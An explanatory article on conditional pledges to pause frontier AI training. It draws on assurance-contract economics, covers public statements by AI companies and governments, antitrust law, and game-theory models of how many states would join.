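# Conditional pledges for an AI pause: commitments that bind a state only once enough others join

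## What is a pledge that binds only if others join?

A conditional pledge is a commitment that binds its maker only if a stated set of others make or keep the same commitment. The simplest example is "We will stop if you stop." Crowdfunding sites use such pledges, and so do most treaties among many states, which bind nobody until enough states have accepted them. Under a conditional pause in frontier AI training, each state would promise to stop training more capable models, but none would have to stop until enough others had made the same promise.

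### What a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, together with the training that produces their successors. In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. A pause halts the training of more capable frontier models, either for a set time or until some condition holds. People may keep using existing models during a pause, because serving a model to users is separate from training it.

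Any actual proposal has to say which training runs count. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) set its threshold at GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Its proposed halt would cover models with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's, but not narrow systems such as software that spots cancer in images. The halt would last until people know how to build systems above the threshold safely and keep them under democratic control. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs and also deployments, which goes beyond a pause on training. Developers passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, so a pause starting now would need a higher one.

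The dangers that make people want a pause cross borders. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky writes that more capable models could do catastrophic harm in areas such as cyberattacks and the making of chemical or biological weapons. PauseAI also warns of a superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control.

A state that stops training AI gives up its companies' next products and whatever scientific or military use its government would have made of them. If a rival keeps training, the rival gets those gains and much of the danger remains. PauseAI acknowledges that "we cannot expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage" by pausing for a long time while others carry on. It also wants individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately without waiting for others. These positions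 are consistent only if the solo pause is short or others soon follow.

### Two reasons for not stopping

The economist Alexander Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) uses an example that carries over well to an AI pause. A plain is flooding. A dike six feet high will hold the river, and anything lower will fail and waste the builders' work. The dike is a public good because it protects everyone nearby once it is built and, as Tabarrok notes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), the builders cannot easily exclude a neighbour who did nothing. It is also a threshold public good, meaning that the benefit exists only once contributions reach a minimum.

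Tabarrok puts numbers on each villager's choice. If everybody helps, each ends up with 900. A villager who stays at home while the others build gets 950, because he has dry land and has done no digging. One who digs while the others stay at home gets −100, and if nobody digs everyone gets 0. Each villager is better off staying at home whatever the others do, so nobody digs and the plain floods, though every villager would rather have had the 900.

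With those numbers, a villager can have either of two motives for staying at home, a point Tabarrok credits to Amartya Sen and the philosopher David Schmidtz. If he expects the others to stay at home, he does the same to avoid losing 100 on a dike that will not hold. If he expects them to dig, he stays at home to gain the extra 50. Only the second villager is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others.

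Tabarrok separates free-riding from the fear of wasted effort with a thought experiment. Suppose every villager refuses on principle to live off his neighbours' work, but none knows that the others feel the same way. The dike may still not get built, because even a person who detests free-riding will not work on a dike that he expects too few others to help build.

A government may decline to pause AI training because it fears being the only one to stop, or because it hopes to keep training while others stop. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since either government can point to its rivals and say that stopping alone would be foolish. A government with the first motive needs assurance that others will stop too. One with the second motive would welcome that assurance, but it will join only if it would lose something by staying out.

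The dike is an imperfect model of a pause, because one absent villager makes little difference to the height of the wall. If a country with leading AI companies stays out of a pause, the training that worried everyone continues there. The states that stopped have perhaps gained some delay but are in a worse position, while the absent country gains a lead and still shares a danger it has done nothing to reduce. A country with no frontier developers can stay out with almost no effect on the others. How far a pause is a threshold good therefore depends much more on which states join than on how many.

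### The assurance contract

In an assurance contract, people agree to contribute to a shared goal, but the agreement binds them only if enough people sign. Crowdfunding is a familiar example. On Kickstarter, a website where people raise money from the public for creative projects, the creator sets a funding goal and a deadline no more than 60 days away. The site collects the pledges only if they reach the goal in time. If a theatre company sets a goal of $20,000 for a production, someone who pledges $50 is charged only if pledges reach that total by the deadline, though the play she pays for may still be bad.

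Other sites have reached the same result with refunds. Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005) describes one called Fundable, which held contributions in escrow (with a neutral party) and returned them all if the group missed its target. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all or nothing* says this kind of funding also gives people who pledge early a reason to recruit others, because their own pledges take effect only if the total reaches the target.

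The guarantee protects the person who pledges, but it does not ensure that the project goes ahead. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that Kickstarter had funded 271,944 projects as of January 2025, with a success rate of 41 percent, so more than half of the campaigns ended with nobody paying and nothing funded. Many of those presumably failed because few people wanted what they offered, so the figure does not measure free-riding, but it does show that assurance contracts often lapse without effect.

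In the flooding village, the mayor can do what the website does. He calls all willing diggers to the town hall and announces that work will begin only if enough of them come to raise the dike to six feet. A villager who turns up when too few others do now gets 0 instead of −100, because no work is wasted. But a villager still gets 950 for staying at home while others dig, so a purely selfish one will still hope that enough of his neighbours turn up without him.

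### From Brubaker to Tabarrok

Economists and philosophers have worked on that remaining problem for half a century. Tabarrok describes Brubaker (1975), in *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?*, as an early proponent of using assurance contracts to provide public goods. Paul Samuelson had argued in 1954 that no decentralised price system could supply such goods properly, because each person gains by sending "false signals" about how little he wants them. The usual conclusion was that governments must supply public goods and tax people to pay for them. States that want a pause have no government above them to tax them, which is much of the reason a voluntary mechanism interests them.

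Schmidtz set out to weaken the argument from public goods to state power. Schmidtz (1988), in *Public goods and the justification of political authority*, his doctoral dissertation, argued that suitable contracts could draw out much larger voluntary contributions than conventional theory predicts, and reported laboratory experiments in support. He allowed that in messier real cases coercion might prove necessary after all. His book *The Limits of Government* (1991) discusses the assurance contract by name, with an AIDS research fund as its example. A review of the book, *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, lists his three reasons why free-riding might not sink such a fund:

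- People may enjoy taking part.
- The organisers may be able to keep some of the benefit, such as the vaccine itself, for those who paid.
- The contract may require everyone to sign, so that no one can stay out and still have the good.

In the village example, the last of these would be a mayor who refuses to build unless every villager agrees to dig. If even one villager stays home, nothing is built and the village floods.

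Most of the objections are to the requirement that everyone sign. The same review points out that it works only if the organiser asks once. If he can return with a shorter list after a refusal, someone who wants the good can pretend not to, hoping that the second contract leaves him out. The political theorist Klosko (1992) adds that an all-or-nothing rule gives great leverage to anyone who refuses, and that in a large society nobody would notice whether a given individual had contributed. Detection is less of a concern for a pause among a handful of frontier states, provided that outsiders can see whether training has stopped. Leverage is a bigger concern there, and so is pretence, because a government can always claim not to believe in the danger.

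Tabarrok's 1998 paper proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. The economist Arnold Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes Tabarrok's example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. If each pays $80, all of them benefit, but all ten must pay because nine payments make only $720. Suppose the organiser offers a $5 bonus. A person who expects the drive to fail should sign to collect the $5, and a person who expects the other nine to sign should also sign, to get a $100 good for $80. According to *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Tabarrok, people keep signing for the bonus until the total passes the threshold. In theory, then, the organiser never has to pay. The organiser must still be able to pay, though, and for a pause in AI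 training it is far from obvious who could offer a great power a bonus large enough to matter.

### Signatures, conduct and capabilities

"If" can introduce three quite different things in a pledge about AI, and public discussion often runs them together.

| The pledge depends on | Example | What settles whether the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Others' signatures | "We will halt once these five states have signed." | A list of signatories |
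| Others' conduct | "We will halt for as long as these five states halt." | Inspections, or other trusted evidence that training has stopped |
| A model's capability | "We will halt if a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon." | Tests of the model |

A pledge can depend on whether others sign or on whether they comply, and even careful readers confuse the two. Schmidtz's contract is enforceable against a signer if and only if the rest of the group "agrees to contribute" enough, which is a condition about signatures. Klosko's summary of the same contract says that it binds each party only if all the others "cooperated", which sounds like a condition about conduct. The difference is hard to notice in crowdfunding, because the website automatically charges every backer as soon as the campaign succeeds. In a pause, however, a state must refrain from training for months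 or years after signing, and the other signatories can't see whether it does unless they have some means of checking.

A pledge conditioned on an AI model's capability is what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. It takes the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ...", and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs more time. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy or even keep the model, which Karnofsky thinks probably means pausing further development when the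 warning signs appear.

An if-then commitment can end in a pause, which is why it gets confused with a conditional pledge. But its condition is about the developer's own model, so it binds the developer whatever anyone else signs. Karnofsky sees an advantage in this form, which is that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can accept the same commitment, since the doubters expect it to require little beyond some testing. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by 2024 were largely commitments of this kind.

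An if-then commitment doesn't address the fear of stopping alone, because the first developer to reach the tripwire must stop while its rivals keep training. A conditional pledge does address that fear, but by itself it doesn't specify when AI becomes dangerous enough to justify stopping. States could combine the two, for instance in a treaty that binds once enough of them have signed and requires a halt once any signatory's model reaches a tripwire.

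### Incentives and belief

Whether a conditional pledge changes a government's incentives depends on what that government prefers. Some governments would pause if they were sure the others would too, and for them the condition removes the risk of pausing alone. The pledge does little to move a government that would rather keep training while the others stop, unless it cannot take effect without that government's signature. If a government would have paused anyway once its rivals did, the pledge only makes that intention public, which may still be useful to rivals who did not know it.

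The other question is whether anyone should believe the pledge. Tabarrok's results depend on his stated assumption that someone can enforce the contract, so that the organiser has to pay the bonus just as a lottery has to pay its prizes. Kickstarter can similarly charge a backer's card. No one has comparable power over a government, and one that has promised to pause once others sign may change its mind when they do.

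## Which conditional pledges to pause AI have been made so far?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both publicly said they might pause AI development if everyone else did. Protesters had already asked for a firmer commitment, and the wording of both statements leaves the companies much room to continue.

### What the protesters asked for

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Michaël Trazzi was on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree" to stop as well.

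By the following summer, a campaign called Stop the AI Race was asking the chief executive of every major lab to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026). In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan describes walking with a crowd in the low hundreds from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters on 11 July.

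Trazzi's condition would be met once the other companies agree to halt, so matching public statements would be enough to start the halt. The marchers' condition requires the other companies to actually halt, so one company has to stop first or all of them have to stop on the same day, and somebody has to judge whether a halt inside a rival company, perhaps in another country, is credible. Neither condition specifies how long the halt would last or which companies count as major.

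For now, a chief executive could meet either demand with a one-sentence statement and start a new training run the same day. Sloan, who would not have joined a march against AI in general, liked that this one had "an actual objective" that somebody could conceivably meet.

### What Hassabis and Anthropic said

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would back a pause that every company and every country joined. He answered, "I think so." The interviewer set that condition, and it is close to impossible to meet because a single absent country would defeat it, even one with no frontier developer. Hassabis also spoke only of backing a pause and didn't promise that DeepMind would stop. Rivals can still learn from his answer that he apparently doesn't think a pause would be a mistake if everyone joined it.

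*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark from Anthropic's research institute, is about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark think the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They write that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers "at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

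That sentence applies only after two conditions are met. First, systems must exist that let developers check that others around the world have stopped, and that prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. The other developers near the frontier must then slow down or stop. Even then, Anthropic only "expects" that it would act, which is a forecast, and it could slow a little instead of pausing. It does not name the companies that count as near the frontier. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and "who adjudicates", but they name no adjudicator or end point in their own sentence.

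They acknowledge that a pause would be hard to verify. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever kept going while the others stopped could take the lead. They point out that governments have built verification regimes for other complex technologies, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that these took decades.

One pledge in the report does not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic says its institute will do research and "take actions to help build the systems" that a credible pause would need. Outsiders can check over time whether it has done so.

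PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted that the report "stops short of a unilateral pledge". In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before the report, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but a sincere company could also have made the statement then.

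### Rules that loosen when rivals carry on

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made their existing safety rules depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangerous capabilities, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

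In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had actually changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also said it would adjust only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

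Such a rule resembles a conditional pledge with the opposite default. Suppose one company says "we will stop if all our rivals stop" and another says "we will hold back unless a rival doesn't". Once everybody's choices are known, both have promised restraint if all the others show restraint, but they behave differently before anyone has moved. The first keeps training until the last rival joins, while the second holds back until a rival gives it a reason to change. The loosening rule therefore produces some caution at once, but one reckless competitor can end it. Anthropic's version is even more fragile because it depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which a rival can erase by training faster.

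### Stopping without waiting for anyone

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training without making this depend on what rivals did. OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its top models in September to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay was "at least six weeks, from November to January", to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security around its weights, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that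 six weeks is substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It finds some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume, and it released new models on 9 November, so customers would hardly have noticed the delay.

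The essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives little reason to see it as a first step towards a joint pause. In it, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a conditional promise, but it depends on Anthropic's own opinion, not on what its rivals do.

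This is hard to reconcile with the June report. If every frontier developer verifiably stopped, authoritarian states would have stopped too, so Amodei's first reason would no longer apply, but his other two would. A rival deciding whether to meet Anthropic's condition therefore can't tell whether Anthropic would then pause, as its institute "expects", or continue, as its chief executive's reasoning seems to allow.

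The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads "infeasible" as referring to a pause by Anthropic or the United States without China. He wants Amodei to say, if he believes it, that he would welcome an open-ended pause "if and only if it included all relevant parties". He suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even then and, if so, wants him to say that. Either answer would be more useful to other companies than the current mixed message.

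Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. A News reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as one reason for common standards. OpenAI did not promise to pause if others did. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the company named nobody to verify the limits and no consequence for breaking them. Still, OpenAI had described the problem that a conditional pledge is meant to solve, which is that a lab that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too.

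### A pledge that never has to be kept

Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the company's rivals would never join. If so, a company can gain goodwill by promising to pause without ever having to stop training, and outsiders cannot tell whether it wants a joint pause or is counting on someone else to refuse.

The usual argument for naming a condition is that it gives rivals something to meet. A company willing to stop then knows what it would get in return and can publish the same condition, and each company that does so leaves the rest with less of an excuse. Relatedly, Sloan praises the marchers for asking for something achievable. He sees the spirit of their demand in Anthropic's June statement, though he finds it "encumbered by a few extra clauses".

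Those extra clauses determine how far this answer applies to Anthropic. Its condition covers only developers at or near the frontier, a much smaller group than Hassabis's every company and every country, so that part is not hopeless. But the condition also requires verification systems that do not yet exist, so rivals cannot currently meet it just by stopping. If they all announced a halt tomorrow, Anthropic could reply that it had no way to check and still be keeping to its terms. Anthropic's offer to help build these systems matters because a company relying on the condition to fail would have little to gain from helping to make it achievable.

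### Why the companies do not simply sign an agreement

A joint contract would remove much of this vagueness, but signing one would be risky under US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so it takes at least two parties to break it. A company can delay its own model independently without violating that section, but three competitors that agree to delay theirs have agreed to restrict what they offer customers, which is the kind of agreement the law was meant to prevent.

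Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to stop competing because competition was making AI unsafe would be making a similar argument. A court might be more willing to accept a narrow technical standard that left companies free to compete in other ways.

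Similar conduct without an agreement is usually lawful. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had each refused to supply new releases to the same suburban cinema, and the Court held that parallel behaviour alone did not prove a conspiracy. So several AI companies could each decide to pause for their own reasons, even in the same month.

A conditional statement falls between these cases, because it tells competitors what the speaker will do in return for their cooperation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, each of whom could see that the others had received it. When they went along with its terms, the Court found a conspiracy without proof of a direct agreement among them. An invitation can lead to legal action even if nobody accepts it. Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts,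 settled a case that the Federal Trade Commission brought in 2006 after the company's chief executive told investment analysts that it would raise prices if its only competitor stopped pursuing Valassis customers.

Those cases concerned prices and commercial terms, and a regulator might well treat a public statement about catastrophic risk differently. A cautious lawyer would still prefer "we expect that we would" to "we will if you will".

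Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by working through government. They may lobby together for a law that imposes a pause on all of them, since the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of government since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Diario TI observes that, in the two proposals of November 2026, OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among labs, while Amodei would write them into law. Amodei's approach largely avoids the antitrust problem and would assure each US company that its domestic rivals were under the same rules, but it would not bind developers in China.

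### What governments have signed

States can agree with one another without this antitrust risk. Neither of two government initiatives from November 2026 is a conditional pledge to pause, though both resemble one at first glance. Some other government may have made such a pledge.

The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list stayed open to new signatories, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

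The declaration has no activation condition, that is, no rule about who or how many must join before a commitment binds. The signatories "commit today" to a framework for cooperation on evaluating models, holding developers responsible and sharing warnings. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training, and the text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. A company can keep that promise by building the mechanisms and never using them. The French and Dutch copies list verification, which a pause would need, among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

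*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Because the two leading AI powers did not sign, even a strict duty to pause would not have covered most frontier training.

Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. They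 do not include a halt to training, although the G20 includes the United States and China, whose signatures a pause would need most.

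## When does a conditional pledge change what a state would choose?

Suppose ten states of equal weight are all training frontier AI. Each state that pauses lowers the danger, which benefits all ten states, itself included, by 3 each. It also loses 10 in products and military uses. The numbers are invented and the unit does not matter. If k states pause, a state that keeps training gets 3k and a state that pauses gets 3k − 10.

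Without a pledge, no state pauses. A state that stops training gains 3 and loses 10, so it ends up 7 worse off whatever the other nine do. If all ten stopped, each would get 30 − 10 = 20, compared with 0 if they all carried on. Both motives from the flooded village apply here. A state may fear wasted effort, because pausing alone would leave it with −7, and it may be tempted to free-ride, because training while the other nine pause would give it 27 instead of 20.

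Now let the states sign a conditional pledge to pause. Assume for the moment that signers keep their word once the pledge binds them.

### When all ten must sign

If the pledge takes effect only if all ten states sign, a state that refuses gets 0, because its refusal prevents the pause. A state that signs gets 20 if the other nine sign and 0 if any of them does not. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. No state can end up pausing alone or training while the others pause.

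This does not guarantee that all ten will sign. Economists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Ten signatures is an equilibrium, but so is every outcome with eight or fewer, because no state could then bring about the pause by changing its own choice alone. Counting each combination of signers separately, there are 1,013 equilibria without a pause and one with it. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a similar contract among 25 people, and only one of them produces the public good.

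Most of these failures are implausible while a state loses nothing by signing. They become more plausible if signing has a downside, such as a fight with the country's own AI companies. Suppose this downside lowers the state's payoff by 1. The state should then sign only if it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the other nine will all sign, because 5 percent of 20 is 1. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each of them about 72 percent likely to sign. A more pessimistic state will refuse, which makes the other pessimistic states right.

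Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, give a formal reason for ignoring outcomes in which a pledge fails when signing is free. In their setting, two neighbours might want a streetlight that costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of them. Each offers any sum, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its price and otherwise returns the money. If each expects the other to offer nothing, neither offers anything, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But neither has any reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that the light won't be built unless he offers at least 0.4, and that a smaller offer can only do worse. If both reason this way, the light is built.

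Bagnoli and Lipman prove that, once such foolish offers are ruled out, the equilibria that survive small mistakes are exactly those in the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for its own members by acting separately. In the ten-state example, refusing is the foolish move, so all ten sign. The theorem assumes that everybody knows what the light is worth to everybody else. Bagnoli and Lipman warn that people who lack this knowledge may offer too little, gambling that the others will cover the difference. Governments deciding on a pause lack it too, since none of them knows how much the others fear advanced AI.

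Bagnoli and Lipman also found that the result weakens when the good comes in several sizes. Suppose one streetlight costs 1 and two cost 2.3, and each of two neighbours values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth buying. But if they buy both, at least one neighbour must pay 1.15 or more. If he cuts his offer by 1, there is still enough money for one light, so he saves 1 and loses only 0.7. To avoid this, Bagnoli and Lipman had to use a scheme that collects money in rounds, each of which buys one more light or nothing. A treaty that made the depth of the pause depend on how many states joined would have the same weakness, because a state could drop out and lose only a little of the pause.

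### When four signatures are enough

Four signatures is the lowest activation condition that leaves the signers better off than they would be with no pause. With three, each pausing state would get 9 − 10 = −1.

| Signatures needed | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | (no outsiders) |

With a condition of four, exactly four states sign. If one of them withdrew, the pledge would no longer bind the other three, and the payoff of the state that left would fall from 2 to 0. If a fifth state signed, it would get 5 × 3 − 10 = 5, compared with 12 if it stayed out. "Nobody signs" is again an equilibrium, because one signature achieves nothing.

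The same reasoning applies at any threshold. A state signs willingly if its signature completes the required number and the joint pause is worth more to it than the 10 it gives up. Tabarrok observes that such a state treats the public good like a private one, since it gets the good only by contributing. If enough others have already signed, the state gives up 10 by signing and gets back 3. Any threshold of four or more therefore removes the fear of stopping alone, but it removes free-riding only if every state's signature is needed.

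Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, proved the general version for a group in which each person makes either a fixed contribution or none, and a public good exists only if enough people contribute. The efficient number contributing is an equilibrium whether or not the organiser refunds contributions when too few people contribute. Refunds add equilibria without removing any. In the ten-state example, the additions include outcomes with one or two useless signatures, which last only because a useless signature does the signer no harm. As Nöldeke and Peña (2020) point out in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, the model by design treats all members as identical and assumes that they all know the threshold and the cost.

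Identical players have a practical problem, which is deciding who gets to stay out. There are 210 ways to choose four signatories from ten states, and in each of them the six outsiders get 12 while the four signers get 2. Suppose the ten governments decide at the same moment, without consulting one another, and each signs with the same probability. A government is indifferent between signing and refusing when these two sides balance:

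2 × P(exactly three of the other nine sign) = 7 × P(four or more of the other nine sign)

The left side is what a government gains when its signature completes the pledge, and the right side is what it loses by signing when enough others sign without it. They balance when each government signs with a probability of about 14 percent. Four or more then sign only about 4 percent of the time. Nöldeke and Peña, who study the version without refunds, show that the chance of success in the best equilibrium of this kind falls as the group grows. Real governments do consult one another, and they can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance which four will sign, although each would prefer to be one of the other six.

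### Paying states to sign

Tabarrok designed his bonus to get rid of the equilibrium in which nobody signs because nobody expects the others to. Suppose the pledge needs all ten signatures and an organiser promises to pay 1 to every signer if it fails. A state that signs now gets 20 if the other nine sign and 1 if any of them refuses. A state that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore strictly dominant, meaning it is better than refusing whatever the others do. In the only remaining equilibrium, all ten states sign and the organiser pays nothing. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a promise to repay every depositor in full if there is a run on a bank, which can prevent the run and so never cost anything.

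The bonus has less effect when four signatures are enough. "Nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium, since a lone signer would collect 1. But a fifth state still gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by signing, so exactly four sign, as before. Tabarrok proves that whenever the contract needs fewer people than there are, exactly the required number accept and the rest enjoy the good without contributing.

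In theory the bonus can be tiny, as long as it exceeds what a government loses by signing. A bonus of 1 would not be enough for a government that lost 2 by antagonizing its AI companies. But the bonus can be far smaller than the value of the pause itself, so offering one between great powers is less absurd than it first sounds.

Someone would still have to offer the bonus. Tabarrok's organiser is an entrepreneur who charges the signers for the public good and keeps the profit, but no entrepreneur could sell a pause in AI training. One of the ten states could sponsor the bonus. It would lose at most 8, if it signed and one other state refused, and would gain 20 if the pledge succeeded. But the others would have to trust it to pay, and its voters might object to paying rivals for a treaty that had just collapsed. A group of wealthy states without frontier developers would be a more natural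 sponsor, because they share the danger and would not be paying competitors, though each of them would also prefer that another put up the money.

That last difficulty has also arisen in environmental treaties. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that payments between states do almost nothing by themselves to increase the cooperation states can sustain. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, included payments to poor countries. In Barrett's account, these payments mostly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay. Unlike those payments, Tabarrok's bonus is due only if the agreement fails, but its sponsors would still have to agree on who guarantees it.

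The bonus also works only if every required state prefers a joint pause. If pausing cost one of the ten states 40 instead of 10, that state would get 30 − 40 = −10 from joining the others, so it would refuse. The other nine would still sign, knowing that the pledge would fail and that they would be paid the bonus. The organiser would then owe them 9 in total.

An organiser who doesn't know what the good is worth to each person has to plan for failures of this kind. In Tabarrok's example, many people have private valuations that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ignoring production costs, the most profitable contract needs about half of them to accept, and it succeeds only about half the time. The bonus it requires is roughly as large as the price each signer would have paid, so it is no longer tiny, and the organiser often has to pay it. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant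 assurance contracts*, argues on similar grounds that these contracts cannot raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some floor.

An organiser dealing with ten governments might learn more about each one than a crowdfunding site learns about its backers, though governments have more reason to mislead. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) reports that the bonus worked in a laboratory test. In it, Tabarrok suggests that private contracts could supply bridges, harbours and canals, but he makes an exception for fleets and armies, which "may require different institutions". An AI pause would halt a technology with military uses, so it is closer to fleets and armies than to bridges.

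### How many states hold together without a bonus

A condition of four signatures adds very little, because the states in the example could hold a group of four together without a written condition. Suppose some states form a group that pauses whenever a joint pause would leave its members better off. A group of four pauses, since each member gets 2. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing to pause, so they would resume training and the leaver would get 0. Each member therefore stays. In a group of five, a member that leaves gets 12 instead of 5, because the remaining four still pause, so it has reason to leave.

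Theorists call such a group self-enforcing, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Its size depends on the 3 and the 10, not on the number of states affected. If a hundred states shared the same danger on the same terms, a self-enforcing group would still have four members getting 2 each, although a pause by all hundred would be worth 290 to each.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two richer models. One determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the response of the outsiders together. In the other, states play the same game repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat in later rounds. According to a study for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the punishment must be harsh enough that no state gains by cheating, and the states that impose it must not be tempted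 to call it off and start afresh. Both models assume that no third party can enforce a treaty. When many countries share the resource, treaties in both models do little to improve on what states would do anyway.

A pause in frontier training may need only a few states, which is the more hopeful case. Barrett's later article argues that problems shared by a few neighbouring countries are easier to solve because few parties are involved and because states that deal with each other often can return favours and retaliate for harm. The states with leading AI companies are also few and deal with each other constantly, although much of the dealing between the United States and China is hostile.

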